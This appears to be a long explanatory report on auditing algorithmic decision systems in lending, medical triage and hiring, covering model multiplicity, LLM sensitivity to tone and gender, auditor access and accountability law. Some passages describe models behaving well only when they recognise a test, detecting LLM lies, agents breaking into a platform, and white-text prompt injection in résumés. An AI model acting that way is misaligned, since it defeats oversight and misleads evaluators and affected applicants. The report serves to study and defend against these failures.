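Suppose the lender trains its network 50 times in this way and gets 50 equally accurate models. The applicant who scored 57 reaches the cut-off of 60 in 19 of them, but the lender happened to keep one of the other 31. The lender can truthfully explain how that model arrived at 57, but not why it should use that model to judge the applicant instead of one of the 19.

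Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, measured how often similarly accurate models give different diagnoses for the same medical image. They trained 50 models for each of 20 combinations of image type and network design, varying only the starting weights of the last layer. With two exceptions, no model was significantly less accurate than the best one in its combination. Yet the share of images whose diagnosis depended on the model ranged from 1.2%, for one network that classified blood cells, to 50%, for one that classified breast ultrasounds.

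The 50% figure overstates the problem, because an image counted as unstable if even one of the 50 models disagreed. As a rough rule for networks like these, two models picked at random disagree about as often as a single model is wrong. For an ultrasound network that is right 85% of the time, two models would disagree on about 15% of patients, which is still a lot to leave to a random seed. Some models may also have been better than others. In one ultrasound combination, accuracies differed by up to 16 points, and a larger test set might have shown that some of that difference was real.

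Upgrading a model can change which people get unstable predictions. On X-rays, a network with nearly four times as many parameters as a smaller one was no more accurate, but predictions for 5.2% of the images changed from stable to unstable or the reverse. Lockfisch and colleagues recommend letting several models vote and sending a case to a doctor when the models disagree.

Equally accurate models don't always disagree this much. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) used records of about 17,500 releases from Catalan prisons to build models that predict reoffending. The models agreed substantially more often than in the theoretical worst case. One likely reason is that they were simple scoring systems with whole-number weights, and the researchers had fixed whether each input could raise or lower the score. Where the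 models disagree, Singh and Castillo propose giving the prisoner the lowest risk rating. A lender could similarly approve any applicant whom at least one of its equally accurate models would approve, but it should first estimate how many more borrowers would default.

A difference between models may also disappear if a person makes the final decision. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) points out that researchers have rarely tested this.

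### Typing errors, tone and gender in patients' messages

*The Medium is the Message* (Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models give the same medical advice when only the presentation of a patient's message changes. The researchers used GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3, and Palmyra-Med, a medical model. The messages came from 61 artificial cancer cases and 147 posts on a Reddit forum where people ask doctors questions. The researchers left out conditions that affect only one sex.

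The researchers made nine altered versions of each message. One swapped the patient's gender and another removed it. One made the tone uncertain and another made it "colourful", with words such as "wow". The other five added exclamation marks, typing errors or extra spaces, or put everything in capitals or lower case. The researchers recorded whether the model advised the patient to manage at home, see a clinician, or get a test or other resource.

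Because language models can answer the same message differently, the researchers sent each one three times and subtracted the changes that occurred without any alteration. These are some of the results for advice to manage at home, in percentage points above that baseline:

| Alteration | Advice changed | Changed to managing at home | Changed to managing at home, wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colourful tone | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
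| Uncertain tone | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| All capitals | 5.4 | 3.6 | 2.9 |

The extra spaces gave the clearest evidence that the models relied on something irrelevant, since spacing has no bearing on illness. The tone results are harder to interpret because a doctor might reasonably take an agitated message as a sign of distress. The typing errors were also more frequent than most people's, at roughly one every six words. Overall accuracy barely changed, so an evaluator who checked only that would have missed the increase in patients wrongly told to stay at home.

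The alterations affected women more than men. With extra spaces, the models made about 7% more errors for women than for men. Under most alterations, they were also more likely to stop advising women to see a clinician, including women who should have seen one.

Gaps in the models' advice remained even after the researchers removed all mention of gender and grouped patients by the gender each model guessed. The best model guessed correctly only 55% of the time, so the advice seemed to follow the guessed gender rather than the actual one. But the illness may have influenced the guesses. In the cancer cases, GPT-4 never recommended urgent action for a patient it guessed was a woman, which could mean that it associates urgent cases with men.

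### Giving doctors the altered messages

A doctor's advice might also change with a patient's tone. Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sense and Sensitivity*, therefore gave altered cases to ten doctors and to five language models that are no longer current. No doctor saw two versions of the same case. On unaltered cases, GPT-4o agreed with the majority of doctors 91.7% of the time, and individual doctors did so 90.5% of the time. A colourful tone lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 10.1 points and Qwen2.5-32B's by 15.9.

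The rewriting might have changed the medical facts, so the researchers repeated the analysis using only cases where most doctors gave the same advice on both versions. Averaged over four alterations, GPT-4o's accuracy still fell by 3.6 points and Qwen's by 13.0, while the doctors' accuracy changed by less than a point. The doctors' result is weak evidence of their consistency, because the researchers had chosen the cases for consistent advice from doctors. The models' losses are better evidence of how the models respond to rewriting, because the researchers didn't choose the cases by how the models behaved.

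In the 2025 study the altered messages led to less care, while in the 2026 study they tended to increase recommendations of unnecessary care. Testers should therefore count errors toward both too little and too much care, even if an earlier test found mostly one kind.

### Newer models

Nobody seems to have repeated the 2025 typing and tone tests on current models and published the results, but studies of related changes show that models are still sensitive to them.

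Wong (2026), in *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage*, gave three of the cheaper models available in mid-2026 the same description of a two-week headache with blurred vision and morning nausea. Only the patient's stated age and gender varied. These are the shares of 30 runs in which each model sent the patient to an emergency room:

| Model | Man, 25 | Woman, 25 | Man, 65 | Woman, 65 |
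|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 23% | 0% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% | 7% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 67% | 7% | 100% | 100% |

Wong attributes the gap to a condition that raises pressure in the skull without a tumour and mostly affects women of childbearing age. The models favoured this diagnosis for young women and were more likely to mention a possible tumour for young men. Gender is therefore relevant to the diagnosis, but Wong argues it should not affect the urgency, because the condition can cause permanent blindness.

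No clinicians took part, so the experiment can't show whether the models sent too few women to the emergency room or too many men. Thirty runs of one message are also weak evidence about other symptoms. Still, Claude's 90-point gap is far too large to be chance.

Other results depend on which part of the answer the researchers examined. In *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models*, researchers added demographic details to requests about dental X-rays. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its diagnosis in 14.1% of comparisons but its treatment plan in 2.0%. GPT-5.4 changed its diagnosis in 7.4% and its treatment plan in 9.0%. Both models almost never changed their assessments of urgency.

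Some of the changes testers see are noise. In *This Treatment Works, Right?* (2026), Yun, Kapoor and colleagues gave eight models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, summaries of medical trials and asked whether a treatment worked. When the researchers asked the same question twice, the answers reached the same conclusion 76.2% of the time. When one question was positive and the other negative ("Does X not work?"), agreement fell to 72.0%. Without the first comparison, a tester would have attributed all 28 points of disagreement to the wording, which accounted for about 4.

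### When the test format changes the result

A test can also make a model look worse than it is. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* describes a test of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health assistant, on 60 scenarios under 16 conditions each. The conditions varied the patient's race and gender, barriers to care, and whether someone played down the symptoms. Epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high-risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026) reports that race and gender had no significant effect, but playing down the symptoms multiplied the odds of less urgent advice by 11.7. That would raise a 10% chance of less urgent advice to about 57%. The assistant's advice was also not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies.

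Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* that the 52% comes from only four scenarios, each in 16 versions. The test also made the assistant answer with one of four letters and did not let it ask questions. When they wrote their own version of an asthma emergency, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the right letter in none of 25 runs but gave the right advice in all 25 when it could answer in its own words. GPT-5.2 was right in 4 runs when it had to choose a letter and in all 25 when it didn't, while two Claude models were right every time in both formats.

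The effect reversed when they gave six models the original four emergencies. The models recommended too little urgency in 17% of answers in the original format and in 50% of free-text answers. However, all of those free-text failures advised seeing a doctor the same day, which was scored as "within 24–48 hours" instead of "now". Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not have access to ChatGPT Health, so they can't say how much of its 52% had a similar cause. But the lender should run its tests in the same format as its live system, and have a person read a sample of the answers scored as failures.

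### Consistently wrong answers and untested changes

In *Sense and Sensitivity*, the medical model MedGemma-27B lost at most 3.6 points under any alteration, but it was the least accurate of the five models to begin with. Lockfisch and colleagues likewise found images that all 50 models got wrong. A vote among the models cannot catch those errors because the models don't disagree. Similarly, a system that subtracted the rent twice for every applicant could pass the lender's invariance tests. Somebody has to compare its figure with a correct one to find the mistake.

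Passing a robustness test also shows only that a model can handle the changes the tester tried. In the 2025 study, typing errors altered advice about tests and referrals by 0.9 points, but a colourful tone altered it by 6.9. Averages can hide problems too. ChatGPT Health showed no significant effect of gender across 60 scenarios, but such an average could easily mask a gap like the one Wong found for a single set of symptoms.

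### Tests that models have seen or can recognise

Once a test is public, a supplier can train its model on the test cases, either deliberately or by accident when it collects text from the web. Suppose a supplier's system changes its decision on only 1 of 300 published rewordings, but on 24 of 300 new ones that the lender's staff wrote following the same instructions. The system has probably learned the published examples without learning to ignore rewording in general. The lender should therefore keep some tests private. It also has to replace them from time to time, because a supplier that runs the model on its own servers can see every test the lender sends. But outsiders can't check whether a secret test is any good.

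A model may also recognise that it is being tested, even if it has never seen the test. Some models write that they suspect this, and Fraile Navarro and colleagues cite research in which language models changed their behaviour when they recognised an evaluation.

Such a change could make most of the test results useless. Suppose a model behaves well whenever it classifies an input as a test, and it classifies 960 of 1,000 test cases that way. A thousand clean results would normally rule out a failure rate above 0.3%. But only the other 40 cases show how the model behaves when it treats an input as real, and 40 clean results can't rule out a failure rate of 7%.

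### Tests from real use and monitoring after release

The obvious remedy is to make tests more like real use. Gourabathina told MIT News (*LLMs factor unrelated information when recommending medical treatments*) that developers often train and test models on medical exam questions, but people then use them for quite different tasks. In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, Ranji argues that the decisive test for diagnostic AI is how it performs in real triage.

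The lender could copy last month's applications, make harmless changes to the copies and run them through the system. The model would have few clues that these were tests, and the mix of applicants would be realistic. But these applications wouldn't test how the system handles a rise in interest rates or a new kind of fraud. Agents that can send emails or move money are harder to test this way, because the lender has to replace those tools with simulated ones, which the agent may detect.

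Monitoring after release covers conditions that nobody thought to test, but harm may happen before anyone detects it. If a lender defines default as three missed payments within two years, it may make another 20,000 decisions before it has the full results for the first loans.

Refusal rates are available immediately, but a change in them does not show whether the decisions are wrong. Suppose the system normally refuses 30% of applicants, and a fault raises this to 40%. The lender needs about 140 applications to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. It receives that many in about five days. If the fault affects only an ethnic minority that submits 300 applications a year, collecting 140 takes more than five months.

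## Choosing and combining checks for a particular system

The lender has a long list of possible checks and probably one analyst to run them. Some of the checks would be useless for its system. For example, rewording tests don't help if applicants enter only numbers, and the analyst can't inspect intermediate outputs if the system is a single network that doesn't display any. Which checks are worth running depends on what could go wrong, whom it would hurt and how much of the system the analyst can see.

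### A procedure for choosing

The best place to start is the damage a system could do. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023) tells assessors to rate that damage first, then identify the risks that could cause it, and then set criteria. The guideline gives no universal thresholds, because an error matters much less in software that suggests how to complete a handwritten word than in software that verifies signatures on contracts. Assessors can also skip whole topics, such as fairness in a factory system that neither uses personal data nor significantly affects people.

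The following procedure applies the same order to the three kinds of check:

1. Name the decision and the people it could harm. "Credit scoring" is too vague, but "refusing a loan to someone who would have repaid it" identifies a victim.
2. List the faults that could cause each harm, including any that applicants or staff have complained about.
3. Write down what the analyst can obtain, such as queries, logs, intermediate outputs, weights, training data and design documents.
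4. Choose the leading check, which is the one most likely to reveal the worst suspected fault with that access. It gets most of the time, though a quick check may still come first.
5. Order the other checks so that each result helps the analyst decide where to look next.
6. Set the sample sizes and pass marks, and decide what happens if the system fails.
7. List what nobody will examine, and why.

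In step 3, the analyst should list actual files and permissions instead of inferring access from a job title. As *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* points out, the same organisation may have different access in different incidents. If no available check can reveal the worst fault, the organisation should get more access or not use the system for that decision.

Step 6 has to come before any testing, because an analyst who has already seen that 1.3% of decisions flipped can easily find reasons why 1.5% would be acceptable. For step 7, Owotogbe and colleagues recommend a prioritised record of unresolved concerns and follow-up tests, so that the next analyst can see what remains to be done.

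### Which faults each check detects

| Fault | Input vetting | Inspecting modules | Robustness testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden input | Yes, from the inventory | Only if a module visibly passes it on | Yes, if the tester swaps that input |
| Wrong target label | Yes, if a reviewer compares the label with the system's purpose | No, because every module may work as designed | No, because decisions can be consistently wrong |
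| Proxy | Yes, through proxy tests and influence figures | Yes, where it causes concept leakage | Partly, by changing names, addresses or dialect |
| Faulty step | Rarely, because the input's influence can look reasonable | Yes | Rarely, if the step fails in the same way every time |
| Brittleness | Rarely | Only which module is responsible | Yes, for the changes tested |
| Unjust objective | No, though the inventory can record who chose it | No | No |

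The hospital algorithm that predicted costs instead of illness could have passed every test in the last two columns.

None of the checks can detect an unjust objective. Suppose a lender trains a model to find the customers who will pay the most in late fees. Even if the inputs were lawful, the label accurate, the modules correct and the decisions stable, the system would still exploit people who are bad at managing money. Amsterdam's Participation Council objected that Smart Check processed too much personal data for the amount of fraud involved, and a more accurate model could not have fully resolved that objection. The checks can provide relevant facts, such as how many people the system selects and who they are, but people still have to decide whether the aim is acceptable.

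### How much access an auditor needs

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. In one of their examples, an auditor suspects that a language model adapts its answers to a user's politics. With queries alone, the auditor can only collect conversations in which this doesn't happen, but white-box access also lets the auditor check whether the model's internal values differ between conservative and liberal users. If no classifier can use those values to tell the two groups apart, the model is unlikely to treat them differently. That would be stronger evidence than many harmless conversations, although a classifier can also fail because it is a poor one.

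Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, call black-box access the minimum an auditor needs. They compare it with access to the training data, the training procedure, or the model's design without its weights, each of which can reveal obvious flaws. But the same data, procedure and design can produce many different models, as happened with D'Amour and colleagues' 50 image classifiers, so an auditor has to test the model the organisation will use. Queries also reveal fewer trade secrets, work on any type of model, and let the auditor try situations that haven't yet occurred.

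Cen and Alur disagree with Casper and colleagues less than their papers' titles suggest. Cen and Alur accept that queries can't reveal a developer's intentions, whether the developer followed good practice, or the reasoning an injured person may need to seek redress. Casper and colleagues still use queries and admit that wider access doesn't guarantee a good audit, since the auditor may lack money, skill or independence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) combines the two positions, with black-box access as the minimum and deeper access where high-stakes questions require it.

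Researchers still disagree about how readily auditors should get more access. Casper and colleagues want auditors to have more whenever an audit calls for closer scrutiny, and think developers can control the risk of leaks. An auditor could run analyses on the developer's servers without being able to copy the model's weights, or work on site as nuclear inspectors do. Cen and Alur are more concerned about trade secrets and cost, and would give auditors more access only when the question being tested requires it. They also doubt that auditors can tailor their methods to every new design.

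Cen and Alur's weakest claim is that black-box results are guaranteed to match how a system behaves in practice. Slack and colleagues' classifiers, which discriminated against real people but behaved well on test cases, are a counterexample. Goyal and colleagues, a team that includes Cen, have since produced another. They simulated a dishonest developer who answers some queries with the model's response to a different input, and used 1,500 small classifiers to train detectors to recognise these false answers. Detectors given only the classifiers' predictions had an AUC of about 0.50, no better than guessing, however many queries they received. With the raw scores and all the internal layers, the average AUC rose to about 0.69.

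More access was much less useful for measuring unfairness. When Goyal and colleagues estimated the gap between two groups' average predictions, increasing the number of queries from 4 to 100 reduced the typical error by 0.04 to 0.10 for all but the smallest detectors. Access to the model's internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The gap is a difference between two averages of the outputs, so the auditor mainly needs more outputs.

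The same paper also tested whether detectors could recognise lies told by four large language models. With access to one internal layer and 100 example conversations, the AUC was 0.92, slightly higher than the 0.90 achieved with 3,000 conversations and no internal layers. But on kinds of lies that were not in the training data, the AUC fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on average, and for some kinds more access made the results worse. White-box access is therefore most useful to an auditor who already knows what kind of fault to look for.

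These results are for particular detectors, and a better one might need less access. The researchers also had labelled examples of manipulation and lying, which a real auditor rarely has. Still, the contrast between the tasks is useful when negotiating with a supplier. An auditor who wants to measure a gap between groups should ask for more records and queries, while one who suspects that the supplier is faking answers should ask for access to the system's internals.

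An auditor should also negotiate the other terms. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, three outside researchers investigated for six days at OpenAI's offices. According to Goyal and colleagues, they were limited to seven questions agreed in advance and couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report.

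### Audits as hypothesis tests

Cen and Alur treat an audit as a hypothesis test to work out what further evidence it needs. The auditor starts with a presumption, such as "this system complies with the rule", and abandons it only if the evidence against it is strong enough. The auditor also has to set a tolerance for false accusations and state any assumptions, for example about which applicants the system will evaluate.

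Their main example is New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in 2023. Employers there may use an automated hiring tool only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The city's rules require enough data for a "statistically significant" result but don't state which presumption the auditor should start from.

That omission can decide the outcome. Suppose a rule allows a gap of at most five percentage points between the shares of men and women that a tool shortlists. The employer gives the auditor records of 200 men and 200 women, and the tool shortlisted 60 of the men (30%) and 40 of the women (20%), a gap of ten points. If the true gap were exactly five points, chance would produce a gap of ten or more about one time in eight. An auditor who presumes compliance and accepts a 5% risk of a false accusation therefore has to pass the tool, while one who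 presumes non-compliance has to fail it because the records don't show that the gap is below five points.

The presumption also affects how much data the employer wants to release. An employer presumed compliant benefits from handing over as few records as possible, while one presumed non-compliant has to provide enough evidence to clear itself.

Once the auditor has settled these questions, they can calculate how much evidence they need. If the true shares are 30% and 20%, an auditor who presumes compliance needs about 900 records from each group for an 80% chance of detecting the violation. An employer with only 400 records would have to let the auditor run test applications as well. New York's rules also exclude applicants who did not state their sex or ethnicity, even if the tool could infer it, so the usable sample may be much smaller than the number of applicants.

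Cen and Alur point out that it is a mistake to demand data until the result is significant, because a significant result can only refute a presumption. If the auditor presumes compliance and the tool does comply, more data will produce a significant result only by chance.

Testing many groups also increases the risk of falsely accusing a fair tool. With 20 independent comparisons and a 5% risk of a false accusation in each, a fair tool would fail at least one 64% of the time. The auditor could lower the risk in each comparison to 0.25%, which keeps the overall risk below 5%, but would then need more records to detect a real gap.

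A hypothesis test suits questions about rates, but it can't establish whether the lender correctly treated the applicant who scored 57. Establishing that requires the kind of substitution that revealed the double-counted rent.

### A plan for the lender's table of inputs

Suppose the lender built its three-module system itself, so its analyst can see everything. The system could harm people who would have repaid but are refused loans, and people who get loans they can't afford. The worst suspected faults are an input that reveals ethnicity and a target label that depends on the collections staff's habits. Input vetting is the main check because it is the best one for both faults.

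The analyst examines the label first because every accuracy figure depends on it, and tests run before the label is fixed may have to be repeated. The analyst then removes unlawful and leaky inputs, retrains the system, and runs the proxy tests.

Suppose the postcode fails, and removing it lowers the sAUC for ethnicity only from 0.81 to 0.79. The other inputs still reveal almost as much, so the analyst checks whether any module uses this information. A clerk calculates the disposable income of 200 applicants by hand. The module's figures don't depend on where people live, but nine are wrong, all for applicants who entered their income after rent.

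This finding suggests a robustness test that nobody had planned. The tester creates pairs of applications that describe the same person's finances, one giving income before rent and the other giving income after rent. The tester labels each figure clearly, so both applications should lead to the same decision. The main robustness tests come last, because every change to the system makes their results out of date.

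For the repaired income module, the lender could require no errors above £50 when the module is checked against 300 new hand calculations, which would rule out an error rate above 1%. The lender still wouldn't know whether the applicants it refuses would have repaid. It could find out by lending small amounts to a random sample of them, but until it does, it should put this question first on its list of unexamined matters.

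### A plan for triage from retinal scans

Suppose a hospital wants to use a two-stage system like De Fauw and colleagues' to decide how urgently patients need treatment. The worst error is telling a patient with an urgent disease to wait. A scan has no list of input columns to review, but a specialist can compare the system's map of the tissue with the scan. The main check is therefore to inspect the modules.

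The hospital starts with a quick check of the inputs, asking which scanners and patients the training scans came from, and whether the "correct" referrals came from a doctor's first impression or from later medical records. Suppose the developer never used the hospital's model of scanner. The analyst then runs 200 of the hospital's scans through the copies of the mapping network. The resulting maps differ noticeably for 24 of the scans, compared with 4 of 200 from a familiar scanner. Specialists examine the maps of those 24 scans and find that most of the errors are in dim images. The developer labels more dim scans and retrains the mapping network, and the tester then checks how much darker an image can get before the map changes.

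The hospital tests the referrals only after that. If a referral is wrong but the map is right, the fault lies in the second network or in something the map leaves out. If the map is wrong, the analyst gives the second network a corrected map to see whether the referral changes.

Urgent cases should have a separate pass mark. Suppose the hospital tests the system on 300 patients, 40 of whom need urgent treatment, and the system misses none of the 40. This result rules out only miss rates above about 7%. To rule out rates above 1%, the hospital needs about 300 urgent cases, which would mean testing roughly 2,250 patients at the same proportion. It can instead select 300 urgent cases from its past records and measure false alarms on a random sample of other patients.

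As with the chest X-rays, a network may be able to infer a patient's sex from the scan, so the hospital should compare miss rates for men and women, and for ethnic groups where it has enough cases. These checks don't cover diseases that the map can't represent, or whether staff follow the recommendations.

### A plan for a language model that shortlists job applicants

An employer that rents a language model to screen job applicants usually can't see the model's weights. But according to *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, it does have the instructions it gives the model, any documents the model retrieves, and logs of the model's answers and tool calls. The system's errors would mainly harm qualified applicants it rejects, who may never suspect a mistake. The employer most fears that the model reacts to names or writing style, so robustness testing takes priority.

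Someone should still read the instructions first, since this takes ten minutes. If they contain five examples of successful past employees, all of them men, the employer has found a problem without running any tests.

The tester then sends 500 résumés twice without changing anything. Suppose 15 decisions differ (3%), and 40 differ (8%) when the names are swapped. The names then probably account for about five percentage points, a difference large enough to detect with 500 résumés. If the employer had set the pass mark at one percentage point above the 3% baseline, it would have needed roughly 4,000 résumés for a good chance of detecting a violation.

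To find the cause, the employer divides the task into two steps. In the first, the model copies each applicant's qualifications onto a standard form that omits the name. In the second, it scores the form. A recruiter can compare the form with the résumé. If swapping the name on the résumé changes the years of experience recorded on the form, the cause is in the first step. If the forms are identical, any difference in the scores must be noise. The form may still contain proxies, such as the name of a women's college, so the analyst has to vet its fields as the lender vets its columns.

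The employer should also test for deliberate attacks. An applicant could hide an instruction to the model in white text on a white page. To test for this, the tester adds such an instruction to 50 weak résumés and counts how many reach the shortlist.

An update to the model may make all these results out of date, so the employer should ask the supplier for notice of updates and rerun the tests after each one. The employer could get deeper access by choosing a model whose developer publishes the weights. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* mentions Llama 4, Qwen and DeepSeek as at least partly open in this way. None of the tests would establish whether the people on the shortlist are good at the job.

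### Why detection rates can't simply be multiplied

Suppose the three kinds of check catch 60%, 50% and 40% of the faults in systems like the lender's. If they miss faults independently, 12% of faults escape all three (0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6). If the two weaker checks catch only faults that the best one also catches, 40% escape. If the three checks overlap little enough in the faults they catch, they could together catch every fault.

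Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, explain why independence is unlikely. Some faults are harder to find than others, so if one check misses a fault, it is probably a hard one and the next check is more likely to miss it too. Suppose half of the faults are easy and half are hard, and within each half the checks miss faults independently:

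| | Easy faults | Hard faults | All faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| First check misses | 10% | 70% | 40% |
| Second check misses | 20% | 80% | 50% |
| Third check misses | 30% | 90% | 60% |
| All three miss | 0.6% | 50.4% | 25.5% |

More than twice as many faults escape as multiplication predicts. For two checks, Littlewood and colleagues give the exact relation:

share missed by both = (share missed by A × share missed by B) + covariance

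The covariance is positive if A and B tend to miss the same faults, and negative if A tends to catch the faults that B misses. If the third check caught 70% of hard faults and 10% of easy ones, instead of 10% of hard faults and 70% of easy ones, it would still catch 40% overall. But all three checks together would miss only 9.3% of faults, fewer than if they were independent.

This also affects how the lender should spend its analyst's time. Repeating the first check reduces the share of faults missed from 40% to 25%. Following it instead with the third check, which is good at finding hard faults, reduces the share to 15%, although that check is weaker overall. Littlewood and colleagues prove that repeating one check never does better than independence predicts, and does worse whenever some faults are harder for it than others. The covariance also matters for locating bugs. *An Empirical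 Study of Fault Localization Families and Their Combinations* (2018), which used 357 software faults, notes that less correlated techniques may provide different information and can therefore do better together than separately.

The lender could estimate the overlap by planting 60 different faults in copies of its system, running all three checks on each copy, and recording which checks found each fault. The estimate would be rough, because people can plant only faults they have thought of. The number of faults found is also a poor measure of how much harm the checks prevent, since finding one error that affects every self-employed applicant is more valuable than finding 20 misspelt labels.

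### Joining the evidence in an assurance argument

An assurance argument states a claim about a system, divides it into smaller claims, and gives the evidence for each. Poretschkin and colleagues build one from the bottom up. The assessor uses tests, documents and planned procedures to argue that the system meets each criterion, then combines these judgements into a judgement about the whole system. Part of the lender's argument that it doesn't refuse people because of their ethnicity might look like this:

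| Smaller claim | Evidence | Assumption | Known gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target label treats groups alike | Review of how staff record missed payments | Staff record them in the same way for everyone | No outcomes for refused applicants |
| The remaining inputs do not act as a proxy | Proxy tests and influence figures | People who state their ethnicity resemble those who do not | Small minorities |
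| The income figure carries no hidden information | 300 hand calculations | The clerk's figures are right | Few self-employed applicants |
| Details that suggest ethnicity do not change decisions | Swaps of names and addresses | The swaps change nothing relevant to repayment | Dialect in free text |

Laying out the evidence this way makes contradictions easier to notice. Suppose the inventory doesn't include the postcode, but swapping addresses changes 3% of decisions, well above the noise. The inventory must be incomplete, and the analyst may find that the address also reaches the system through the bank statements. The error can also be in the test. If a reworded explanation changes a decision, the intermediate outputs may show that the tester accidentally changed "two missed payments" to "several". In both cases, the lender has to find out which result is wrong rather than average the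 two.

The column of assumptions helps the lender notice when several pieces of evidence depend on the same source. If three pieces of evidence all use the same loan records, the argument would look well supported, but one fault in those records could invalidate all three. For any important claim, the lender should try to include at least one piece of evidence from another source, such as interviews with refused applicants.

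Under Poretschkin and colleagues' procedure, a system that doesn't meet a criterion can still pass. The assessor records the discrepancy and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable, given the damage it could cause. The lender might accept that it hasn't tested dialect if a loan officer reads every application that contains free text. It would then need evidence that the officers do this and that they treat dialect fairly. The assessor also has to consider conflicts between aims. For example, publishing more about how a system works could help an attacker.

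Their catalogue doesn't cover how several AI components interact. A lender with three modules therefore has to add a claim that they work together correctly, and support it with tests on complete applications.

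## From findings to accountability

The lender's analyst found nine wrong disposable income figures among 200 applications, all caused by the double-counted rent. At that rate, about 450 of the year's 10,000 applicants had a wrong figure. The analyst's report helps them only if somebody has to act on it.

In *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) write that any arrangement for accountability has to settle who is accountable, for what, to whom and under which circumstances. For example, the lender's head of lending might answer to refused applicants and the financial regulator for every refusal caused by a wrong figure, whenever an applicant complains or a check finds a fault.

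### What has to happen after a finding

The lender needs to make a named person responsible, because if "the data team" is responsible, each member can blame another. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with other US bank regulators, describes a reviewer with the expertise to criticise a model, enough independence to be objective, and enough standing to get it changed. An analyst who lacks that standing could report the rent error every year without getting it fixed.

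The person accountable for the decisions also needs records. To find out whom the lender wrongly refused, the analyst reruns the year's applications with the repaired module. Suppose 120 refusals become approvals. The analyst can identify those 120 people only if the lender saved every applicant's original inputs and the exact version of each module. If the lender had saved only the final scores, it would know roughly how many figures were wrong but not which applicants they belonged to.

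Somebody must also be able to correct decisions or stop the system, as the Amsterdam alderman did when he ended Smart Check. The lender can decide in advance when to stop using a module. For example, if more than 1% of sampled income figures are wrong, loan officers calculate incomes by hand until the module is repaired. The manager who answers complaints needs the authority to switch off the module.

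Applicants need a way to contest decisions because they know things about their own finances that no check covers. Ragnedda and Ruiu want auditors to verify that people can obtain the relevant information, challenge data and classifications, reach a responsible human decision-maker and get a timely remedy. The lender could test its complaints process as it tests its model, by submitting 20 complaints about known errors and counting how many a loan officer corrects within a month. The lender also has to check that the repair worked, and audit the system again when something important changes.

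### Explaining a decision to the person affected

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) lists the minimum safeguards when an organisation makes such decisions on the basis of a contract or consent: the person can ask for a human to intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision. A loan officer who approves every score without looking at the case does not count as human involvement. People are also entitled to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

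The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted that phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). According to the Swiss banking-law centre CDBF, a mobile phone operator had refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit rating by Dun & Bradstreet. A Vienna court had ruled that the customer should receive, among other things, the mathematical formula behind the score. The Court of Justice held that the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how, and that handing over an algorithm is not enough.

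The Court added that it "could in particular be appropriate" to tell the person to what extent different data would have led to a different result. This supports using influence tests to explain decisions, but such a comparison may not always be enough, because the person must still be able to understand which data the company used and how.

The applicant who scored 57 shows why that matters. Correcting the disposable income from £150 to £850 raised the score by 9 points, so if the score rises evenly with income, about £385 would have been enough to reach 60. The lender could truthfully say, "You would have got the loan with £235 more disposable income a month," but the applicant couldn't tell from this that the lender had used the wrong figure. If the lender instead said, "We calculated your disposable income as £150, and would have approved you at £385," the applicant could spot the mistake,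 knowing that the true figure is £850.

A company cannot refuse to explain a decision just by claiming a trade secret. It must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's. Rijo reports that an Austrian court applied the ruling in May 2025 and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply the information.

Since February 2026, UK law has allowed significant automated decisions, subject to safeguards, unless they involve special categories of data, such as health or ethnicity. California's rules on automated decisions apply from January 2027.

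### Duties on data, records and robustness

The EU's AI Act contains duties that roughly match the three checks. They cover "high-risk" systems, which include those that assess creditworthiness or screen job applicants. The US bank guidance covers similar ground but is not binding:

| | EU AI Act | US bank guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Input vetting | Data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors | Banks assess the quality and relevance of data |
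| Inspecting modules | Systems must record events automatically | Banks document their models and consider how they depend on each other |
| Robustness testing | Systems must be appropriately accurate, robust and secure | Banks test models on new data and monitor them as conditions change |
| Status in December 2026 | Not yet applicable | In effect since April 2026, but not enforceable |

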